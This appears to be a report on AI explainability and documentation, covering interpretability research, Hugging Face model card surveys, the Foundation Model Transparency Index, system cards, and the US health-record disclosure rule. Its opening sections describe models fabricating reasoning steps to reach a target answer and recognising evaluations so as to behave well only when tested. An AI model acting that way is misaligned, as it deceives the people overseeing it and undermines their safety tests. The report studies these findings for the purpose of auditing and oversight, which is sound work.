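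The method did reveal false reasoning in the model's written steps. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to reach and made up an intermediate result that would lead there. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. Finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

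### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading groups in the field, had shifted its main goal from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems. The team had been disappointed by progress on the larger goal, including its own. Nanda, who leads the team and helped to found the field, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

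Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, measuring how closely the features could reproduce the original activity. A gap always remained and showed no sign of closing, and the team didn't know how small it had to be for the features to be useful. The features often gave poor results on practical tasks. For instance, the team had expected a classifier built from them to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't.

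The team still found the tool good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but its favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic and used a much simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0 per cent rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

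They could do this without understanding most of the model's workings. Partial knowledge of a model's internals can therefore make a test more trustworthy, even when it can't explain any particular output. People who prefer to rely on testing have a good reason to fund interpretability research, since without it they might have accepted the result of zero.

The reassessment is one team's judgement about where to focus its effort, and the team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment. But the team has strong professional reasons to be optimistic, so its reassessment deserves more weight than a sceptic's doubts would.

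### Results from 2026

Research since then has made some parts of the job easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity directly into English. One model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have kept much of the information.

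*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, reports that the descriptions showed Claude registering that it was being evaluated on 26 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations with real users. Nobody could have learned this from what the model wrote. The post also warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they change with the layer of the network that researchers examine, so an auditor should confirm a repeated theme in some other way before reporting it as a finding. A description can be good enough to rebuild the numbers and still be partly untrue, just as a surrogate can match a network's scores for the wrong reasons.

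Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose neurons mostly have one recognisable function. The smallest group of neurons the researchers found that could account for the model's choice of the word "eat" in one sentence had 11 neurons. The word kept 95 per cent of its original probability when every other neuron was switched off, and 20 per cent when only those 11 were switched off.

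If the full model had given "eat" a probability of 60 per cent, the 11 neurons alone would give it 57 per cent, and the model without them would give it 12. With a perfect explanation, that last figure would be zero, so other neurons must have contributed too. This is still an unusually compact and well-tested account of something a language model did, but it is a single example from a model built for research. Google DeepMind's team had seen no sign that inherently interpretable methods would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

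AI may do more of the work of explaining models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain 84 partly artificial circuits, which are groups of parts that together perform a task inside a model. The circuits had 163 labelled components, so the researchers could check the agents' answers. The agents proposed what each part did, tested the idea by intervening, and revised it. The researchers also studied a circuit for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, a model not built for the test. They found the agents promising but concluded that reliable validation was still the main obstacle. If agents could cut two hours of a researcher's time to a minute, the time needed to trace an output would matter much less, but someone would still need to determine which explanations were true.

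Researchers also keep finding internal patterns that affect what models do. An April 2026 paper listed on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, shows that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence what it writes. Findings like this improve general knowledge of a model but don't explain why it wrote a particular sentence. Progress on such explanations is far behind what Anthropic would need to reliably detect most problems by 2027, the goal Amodei described.

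### Which promises a vendor could keep

A vendor can promise a complete causal account of every output from a points table or another model small enough to read. Researchers have come close to such an account for a few tiny networks, such as the one that learned clock arithmetic. Nobody has produced one for even a single answer from a commercial language model. No theorem forbids it, since Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns only what people can infer from attributions. But Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description of the mechanisms would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph, which a person couldn't follow. A vendor that promises a complete account of a large network's outputs today can't deliver it.

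A vendor can, to some extent, give a faithful reason for each output if it is careful about what it calls a reason. The hospital's vendor can rerun its network and truthfully tell every patient something like "with one emergency visit instead of two, your score would have been 27 per cent". The European judges thought this kind of counterfactual might be enough for CK.

A single change that alters a model's result may not reveal the main reason for that result, and sometimes no single change alters it. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and kidney disease, and either would be enough to put them in the high-risk group. Removing one diagnosis leaves the patient in that group, so a test of single changes would show no effect from either. A vendor whose model uses 400 fields could test all 79,800 pairs, but there are more than 10 million groups of three. The vendor should therefore promise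 true statements about the changes it names, and state that they may miss the effects of combinations.

The same approach works less well for a language model. The hospital could have the model write its recommendation 20 times with a patient's two falls in her notes and 20 times with them deleted, then compare the results. That would show whether the falls mattered, but not why the model chose a particular phrase. The model's written reasoning can't be relied on to explain that until someone has measured how faithful it is for that task. A vendor can offer such comparisons for selected decisions, but it can't honestly promise a faithful reason for everything a language model writes.

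Convincing reasons are easy to supply, but the person affected is also supposed to be able to act on the reason, so it needs to be true. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, using SHAP to decide whether to raise or lower an input usually worked about as well as guessing. A loan applicant who followed such advice for a year could end up with a worse score than she started with.

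## How complete and candid published documentation is

Supporters of documentation see stating the limits of explanation as a promise that developers can keep today, because it takes only a round of tests and about a page of text. Most of these documents are public, so outsiders can check how many developers keep the promise. They usually look on Hugging Face, which displays each model's card on the model's page.

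### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's Documented in AI?* (2024), by Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues, analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The survey left out models that had no card, and a count of filled sections can't show whether their contents were true or useful.

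The site has grown much larger since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found that 67 per cent had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. The vendor's entry on explanations for the hospital is about 200 words long, so it would fill most of a card of median length.

The missing third of model cards matters less than it seems, because many models on the site are experiments that hardly anyone uses. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 66,909 of 967,002 older and larger models had at least two likes. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all the most-downloaded models have some kind of card.

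Laufer and colleagues traced models that developers had adapted from other developers' models. They found that model cards tend to get shorter with each generation and to use more templates and automatically generated text. A hospital that buys a tool built on an adapted model may therefore get a less detailed card than the original developer wrote.

Wu and colleagues ran a keyword search on 18 popular model cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. They had drawn ten cards from the most-downloaded tenth of their models and ten from the most-liked tenth, with two cards in both samples. With so few cards, the true share among popular models could plausibly lie between about 40 and 87 per cent. The search also counted cards that stated only what the model was for, so fewer than 12 may describe limits. The sampled cards had a median of more than 1,000 words,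 about twice as many as popular cards generally, so the typical popular card may well contain less.

Even long cards have gaps. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) picked 48 cards from the 1,000 most popular models on the site, each with at least 1,000 words of description and no two from the same organisation. They sorted the contents into standard sections, mostly from Mitchell's original proposal. Only three cards had no caveats, but 19 listed no uses to avoid. Forty-four gave no results for combinations of characteristics such as age and sex, the kind of results that would have shown the hospital that its network missed so many older men.

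In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) recorded whether each of 100 Hugging Face model cards covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, test measures and computing needs. About 65 per cent covered safety tests, about 60 per cent covered uses to avoid, and only about 20 per cent covered interpretability. Even if the 100 cards were a random sample, the share covering interpretability across the whole site could be anywhere from about 13 to 29 per cent.

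The same cards contained 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. A buyer comparing two cards may have to look for the same fact under unrelated headings, and an automatic search can easily miss it.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) used a smaller sample but asked more precise questions. They compiled 43 requirements for model documentation, mostly from 26 published guidelines, and checked ten model cards against them. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending in early 2025. Two of the requirements concern explanations: a card should state how the model generates them and for whom, and how the developer tested their quality. None of the ten cards met either requirement.

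This fits the 20 per cent figure reasonably well. If a fifth of all cards covered explanations, a random sample of ten would include none of those cards about 11 per cent of the time. The ten cards were also for models that handle language, speech or images, which are much harder to explain than models that use a table of patient data.

The guidelines are partly to blame. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that 21 of the 26 call for a description of how and for whom a model generates explanations, but none covers how those explanations were tested. The original model card proposal covers neither. IBM's FactSheets and a University of Bristol framework specific to explainability cover both. A developer could follow almost any of the guidelines and still publish explanations whose fidelity to the model is unknown.

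None of the ten cards discussed trade-offs between competing aims either. Seven years earlier, Burt and colleagues had advised organisations to document any accuracy they gained by giving up explainability.

A developer who omits explanations from a model card isn't being dishonest, since the card contains no promise of them. But readers can't tell whether the developer tried to explain the model and failed, or never tried.

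### What the Transparency Index measures

Large companies can afford better documentation than a student who uploads a model. The longest-running check on what these companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a company has disclosed particular facts, and they give one point for each yes.

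*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 per cent of them, and the companies could then dispute their scores. IBM got 95 points, the most in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, though the abstract gives it as 40.

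That looks like a collapse, but the list of companies had changed. The paper's figures allow a rough division of the fall of 17 points:

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|
| Five companies left, whose scores had averaged about 63 | −3 |
| The nine companies that stayed got lower scores on average | −5 to −6 |
| Four companies joined, with scores averaging 21.5 | −8.5 |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from scoring different companies. The remaining five or six points reflect both harder questions and less disclosure. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were unchanged. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score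 the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 questions.

Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could publish new facts in the report itself. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's 37-point drop also partly reflects its switch from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

Still, some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and its energy use, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed these facts a year later. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Among the nine companies that stayed in the index, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29.

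Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

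None of the 100 questions is about whether a company can explain its model's outputs or how faithful its explanations are. The closest one is about whether users can see the steps a model writes before its answer. IBM's 95 points are good evidence that it discloses how it builds and sells its models, but they don't support its promise that every decision can be traced and explained.

Scores like these depend heavily on the questions. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models rate the public documentation of 50 models, with nearly half the points allotted to safety tests and serious risks. xAI, which came joint last in the Index, scored about 80 per cent in this rating. The Index covered an earlier model, Grok 3, and many of its questions were about training data, computing power and customers. A buyer should therefore check the answers to the questions that matter to it before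 relying on a total score.

The biggest gap among the 50 models concerned deceptive behaviour. That topic was worth four points per model, and together the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Interpretability wasn't on the list, although the same researchers had found it missing from most cards.

### System cards from four large developers

The best-known developers publish by far the longest documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. AI CERTS's *Meta AI debuts Muse Spark frontier model* gives the length of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* as 158 pages. It also notes that the report came out weeks after the model, so the first customers did not have it.

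Length is a poor measure of candour. The longest model card that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face has about 2.8 million words, but that doesn't make it the most candid. Anthropic's 319 pages leave out a good deal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters (the settings a model learns), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. IBM, by contrast, told the Index in one sentence that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million.

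According to Wan and colleagues, the companies now give longer answers partly because they acknowledge or justify not disclosing information. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

But a developer can keep its methods secret and still be frank about how its model fails. The 2025 Index shows this in the percentage of questions that each company answered well enough to earn a point:

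| Company | Properties of the training data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| Meta | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The two columns on the right matter more to the hospital, because a nurse needs to know which patients the network gets wrong, not how many processors the vendor used.

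All four large developers have published newer documents since then. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added what may be the card's most useful sentence, a warning in the alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the card's change log, OpenAI dates the addition and tells readers to weigh it alongside the remaining failures and the signs that the model could recognise tests. OpenAI also published a short safety overview, which describes the model as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. That claim indicates an improvement but not how often the new model still fails.

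Anthropic's June card also has a change log. Two days after publication, the company corrected one chart's description, the labels on several others, and the setting at which the model had done best on a test of running a business. These corrections are short, but they let readers see what the company got wrong. Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026) on 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so the June figures were current for less than three months.

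Google's documentation has improved from a low point in spring 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company promised to disclose its models' abilities and limitations, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following spring without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, and that it still hadn't appeared a week later. That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than earlier cards had contained. Google now keeps a public list of its cards with the date of each, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that it updated on 13 October 2026, but customers can't learn from a date what has changed, only that something may have.

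Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, but it now promises that its safety reports will include limitations and "where our evaluations fell short". Its report on Muse Spark covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and the model's general behaviour. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* extends the series to a version that outside developers can build into their own products.

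The four companies treat interpretability differently. Mamirov and colleagues compared five developers' cards from 2025. Their summary of Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 lists interpretability studies, but their summaries for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 do not. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on how often the model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded or rewarded. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes the training accident that made a model's written reasoning less informative. Meta's two reports focus on tests of the model's behaviour.

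A hospital can't learn from this documentation whether the reason a model gives for one patient's score is true. A developer with customers in many industries can't measure the fidelity of the model's explanations on each customer's task for a general system card, so the company that builds the hospital's product from the model would have to do it.

### Cards drafted by language models

Writing a card takes time, so developers may be tempted to have a language model do it. Toma and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on their 48 cards.

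Their simpler tool, MCTidy, moves the contents of an existing card into standard sections. It lost 4.5 per cent of the separate facts in the median card and misplaced content in 2 per cent of sections. People had to correct invented or misread content in 147 of the 1,440 sections, mostly vague statements about who might use the model. MCTidy is a good way to deal with 97 different headings for the same thing, if somebody checks the result.

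The other tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from a model's files and any research paper about it. A jury of language models compared the new cards with the files they cited and found no errors in 26 of the 48. In the rest, the median card had one faulty section. About 60 per cent of the errors misstated a source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. About 23 per cent were guesses that filled gaps, such as inferring from one model's name that it specialised in a language.

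These results are encouraging but probably overstate the tool's performance. All 48 models were popular and well documented, and the tool did noticeably worse without a research paper. People didn't check whether the jury's verdicts were right. The researchers also report that the new cards were very similar in meaning to the originals, scoring an average of 0.9 out of 1. But the sections that matched best included several in which both cards contained little or no information.

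The tool had more trouble documenting limits. It left the caveats section empty in 12 cards and the recommendations section empty in 11, while each was empty in three of the originals. The developers had presumably learned some things from using their models that they never put in a file or a paper. In these cases the tool at least wrote "Insufficient information" instead of making something up.

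A language model that only reads files can't report a limit that nobody has tested. If the hospital's vendor had never compared its surrogate with its network, no file would contain the figure of 82 per cent for surgical patients, and the best possible draft would state that nobody had tested the explanations. The vendor could instead give an AI agent the network and 10,000 past records and have it run the comparison. The hospital would then have a measured figure, but the agent's contribution would be the test, since a person could write the figure down in a minute.

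Automatic drafting could make documentation harder to judge. Buyers can now take an empty section as a sign that the developer may not have done the work. If every model card is complete and fluent, buyers will lose that sign and have to ask for the test results behind each statement.

### Why developers leave limits out

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. It also said that details of its training data could help someone poison that data with false material. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing what they trained on. Some of these reasons are fair, but they hardly apply to fidelity results, which reveal almost nothing about a model's design.

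A developer has a better reason to keep quiet about faults. Published test results can help a competitor's sales team, and Wan and colleagues think that reporting risks could also expose a company to lawsuits. Suppose two vendors' explanations both fail for 18 per cent of surgical patients, but only one vendor publishes the figure on its card. Unless a hospital comparing the cards treats the missing figure as worse than the published one, the vendor that disclosed the fault loses the sale. OpenAI took a similar risk when it published its child-safety classifier's weak results, because the makers of rival classifiers don't publish cards for them.

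Documentation also costs money. Mamirov and colleagues point out that a good card needs engineers, safety researchers and communications staff to work together, and that these teams usually work separately. A company hurrying to release a model can easily put the work off.

Buyers can give companies an incentive to disclose more about their models. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask questions than a casual user does. But this comparison covers only 13 companies, and some business customers evidently don't insist on transparency. Amazon, one of the four business suppliers, scored just 39, and another company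 refused to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses.

Companies seem to disclose more when asked precise questions. Of the 16 companies that had committed to the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies scored by the Index disclosed their measures after being asked about them. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of the disclosures. Scores also rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their first results and could clarify or add to their answers. Companies could therefore publish much of the missing information when specifically asked for it.

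Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that voluntary promises can be unreliable. A law might work better, but there is still little evidence for this. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored about 11 points higher in the Index than those that haven't. However, Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, think it is too recent to have caused the difference. They expect the AI Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data to have more effect, because the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from companies that build foundation models.

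If a law required only a section on the limits of explanation, every developer would probably write one. In the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined, many developers already mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but few described them in any depth. To get more detail, lawmakers would have to require developers to report the result of a specific test on specific groups of people, and to write "not tested" where they had no result.

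## Whether documentation is read and changes decisions

The United States requires the disclosure of 31 facts about each predictive tool in certified health-record software. The government is ending this requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because it found no sign that anyone had read the disclosures. If nobody reads such documents, a hospital's vendor could write an excellent model card without changing any decisions.

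### The 31 facts

The requirement came from HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability), a rule the Department of Health and Human Services issued in January 2024. The department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health-record software. Developers need not take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96 per cent of them had it in 2021.

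The disclosure duty took effect in January 2025, and the rule called the 31 facts source attributes. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a guide for developers, reproduces the text of the regulation. The 31 fall into nine groups:

| Group | Facts | What the hospital could learn about a readmission score |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built it, who paid for it and what the number means |
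| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff it is for, and whether it informs or replaces a decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | That nobody should use it to send patients home |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whether it uses race or age, and how closely the training patients resemble the hospital's own |
| Fairness in development | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it elsewhere, and on whom |
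| Measured performance | 5 | How well it predicts, and whether anyone has studied its effect on patients |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks that it still works |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer retrains it and corrects faults |

A developer without an outside test could mark that information as unavailable, so the rule made the gap visible without forcing anyone to carry out a validation. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the facts had to be in plain language, and users had to be able to see them on the screen or through a link.

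Much of this overlaps with the original model card. None of the 31 facts concerns how the tool explains an individual score or how faithful such an explanation is, so the 78-year-old woman's nurse could have read them all without learning why the score was 34 per cent. A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) defends the cards as a matter of "explainability", but a footnote defines the term, following ONC, as developers' ability to explain in plain language how their models are meant to be used.

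The duty applied to tools that the record company supplied. If the hospital bought its network from another vendor, the record software still had to have room for the 31 facts, but the rule didn't require that vendor to fill them in.

ONC was enthusiastic at first. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published the month before the duty began, urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

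### Why the government changed its mind

A year later ONC proposed removing all 31. The draft rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI that HTI-1 cited and, in a new order, told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. ONC also gave four reasons of its own.

The first was that clinicians didn't use the information. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use it during care. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable.

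Its second reason was that the expected savings hadn't appeared. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It had since found no published research showing that hospitals were choosing or using AI any better.

Developers also complained that the rule was unfair, because technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without disclosing anything. ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to treat both groups alike. Developers also said the work was burdensome and held back innovation.

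ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office scaled back its plans considerably. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but, as Vaidya (2026) notes in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, it removed 14 and revised seven. The final rule still removes source attributes, along with two related duties that Pennic (2026) describes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Developers no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, or regularly review and update what they disclose about them.

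In Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, a more cautious claim than "not a single one". The summary gives two other reasons: the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule applies to them.

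The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it can't be compared with the cost of the cards alone. It is also a forecast, like the $3 billion estimate the department seems to be answering. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, predicts that developers will have more time for what hospitals need. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

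### What the defenders of the cards could show

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered the proposal point by point in the February 2026 letter. His office began asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated this information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether that reduced bias.

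This is good evidence that hospitals lacked the information, but weaker evidence that they used it once they had it. The inquiry began more than two years before the duty began, and the letter doesn't give the number of hospitals or describe a decision that a card changed.

Bonta also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90 per cent of them rated transparency about AI as important. Support was especially high for publishing a model's limitations and risks. The letter adds that the coalition has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial.

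People who join a coalition to promote responsible AI are likely to approve of transparency, and approving of it takes no effort. The participation of the 36 health systems is better evidence, because introducing a card takes some effort. But it shows only that they were willing to try the cards, and staff can ignore a form that their hospital has adopted.

The letter's most practical argument concerns Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics. The source attributes included this information, so a compliance officer had a legal reason to read that line of the card, whether or not any doctor did. The officer will now have to get the information from the vendor in some other way.

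Bonta also describes a tool that insurers and hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated medical need from past spending. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them and they looked healthier than they were. If a model card had stated that the tool predicted cost, a buyer might have spotted the danger. But researchers established the bias by comparing the tool's scores with patients' actual health, so the case supports outside audits at least as strongly as it supports documentation.

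According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the cards. Some commenters pointed out that ONC was looking for the wrong readers, because the people who need a card are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. At least one handbook on governing AI tells such teams to use it. Its *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* makes the source attributes a required item on the checklist for accepting a clinical AI tool, though this doesn't show that anyone has read the card.

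Counting how often people open a document can be a very misleading measure of its influence. Suppose the eight members of a hospital's purchasing committee each read a model card once and reject the tool because of what they read. A log of openings would show eight people, none of them bedside staff, even though the decision applied to the whole hospital, including 2,000 nurses who would have used the tool.

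### What a year of silence shows

ONC's claim that it had no public evidence was probably true, but the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that hospitals weren't using the cards if their use was unlikely to become public.

Suppose an official initially thinks hospitals are as likely to use the cards as to ignore them. Suppose also that, if hospitals do use them, there is a nine in ten chance that someone will publish proof within a year. Finding no proof after a year should then cut the official's estimate that hospitals use the cards from 50 per cent to about 9. If the chance of publication were only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent.

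The second case seems much closer to the truth. The duty began in January 2025, and ONC published its proposal that December. Hospitals often keep software for years, so many would not have bought a new predictive tool in that time. Those that did had little reason to announce that a card had led them to reject a product. Research is also slow. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model appeared about 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered, and a study of purchasing decisions would also need to find hospitals willing to discuss them.

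ONC's evidence about clinicians came even earlier, less than four months after the duty began. To support the claim that they lacked the time or background, ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association. The association's members may well be right, but they had a financial interest in the claim because they had to produce the cards.

Better evidence should have been available. ONC cited companies' own counts to show that clinicians used a different feature, which combines a patient's medication lists. Epic's customers, for example, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. Record software can evidently count what people do with it, but ONC cited no such count for source attributes, and a count for all of 2025 couldn't have been finished when the proposal came out.

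None of this shows that the cards worked. People who want to require documentation from companies should have to show that it does some good, and after a year the cards' defenders couldn't name a hospital that had changed its mind because of one. Bonta argued that if staff found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. A sensible compromise would have been to keep the requirement for two more years while companies reported how many people opened the cards and ONC asked a sample of purchasing committees what they had done with them. The government could then have used this evidence to decide whether to keep the cards.

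### Whether a card makes a model more popular

Experiments can answer the question more directly, though most have tested outcomes that are easy to measure. Liang, Rajani and colleagues surveyed model cards on Hugging Face and also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding these cards was associated with a moderate rise in weekly downloads.

This is useful because developers may need a selfish reason to write a model card. If the rise is real and general, a developer who spends an afternoon on documentation gets more users.

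However, download counts don't measure whether people decided to rely on a model, or whether those decisions were good. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a company whose servers reload the same model every night adds to the total without anyone reading the documentation. With only 42 models, a mention in a popular tutorial could also noticeably affect the average.

More downloads may not be the right goal, since a card that lists serious faults should turn some users away. If the vendor's card states that the product's explanations fail for 18 per cent of surgical patients, a surgical hospital ought to read it and buy something else. To test whether cards improve choices, researchers would have to give people a task and several models, some unsuitable for reasons disclosed only in the cards, and count how many people pick a suitable one.

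### What readers and writers do with documents

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan, Margaret Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people, first experts in machine learning and ethics, and then analysts who used machine learning models at work without being trained in them. The participants thought aloud as they used ordinary model cards and interactive ones, which let readers try the model on new examples.

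The ordinary card served the analysts badly because its authors had written mostly for experts. Being able to experiment helped the analysts understand and question a model, as did plainer wording, visual cues and clear warnings. The study is a good guide to designing a card, but it can't show how much the analysts' decisions improved, because the researchers recorded opinions and behaviour in interviews and didn't score decisions.

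Karen Boyd came closer to a proper experiment in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical faults, and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those 11 opened and consulted the datasheet without being required to, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the other 12.

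So at least some people read documentation when it is in front of them and is relevant to their work. But 23 people is a very small sample, and people who notice a problem may not fix it. An engineer with a deadline, for example, may notice that the data is biased and use it anyway.

Documentation might also change the behaviour of the person who writes it. Avinash Bhat, Austin Coursey and colleagues tested this in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023). They had found a large gap between what the model card proposal asks for and what developers publish, so they built DocML, a tool that works inside the software where data scientists write code. It reminds them to fill in the model card, especially its ethics sections, while they are still developing the model, and links the text to the relevant code. In a laboratory study, the tool helped participants produce better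 documentation.

That study measured the quality of a document. It did not test whether those developers would have built better models or whether anybody would have used the documents. Still, writing documentation during development seems right, because a vendor who has to fill in a fidelity figure then may discover the problem with surgical patients while there is still time to fix it. That would help the hospital even if nobody there ever opened the card.

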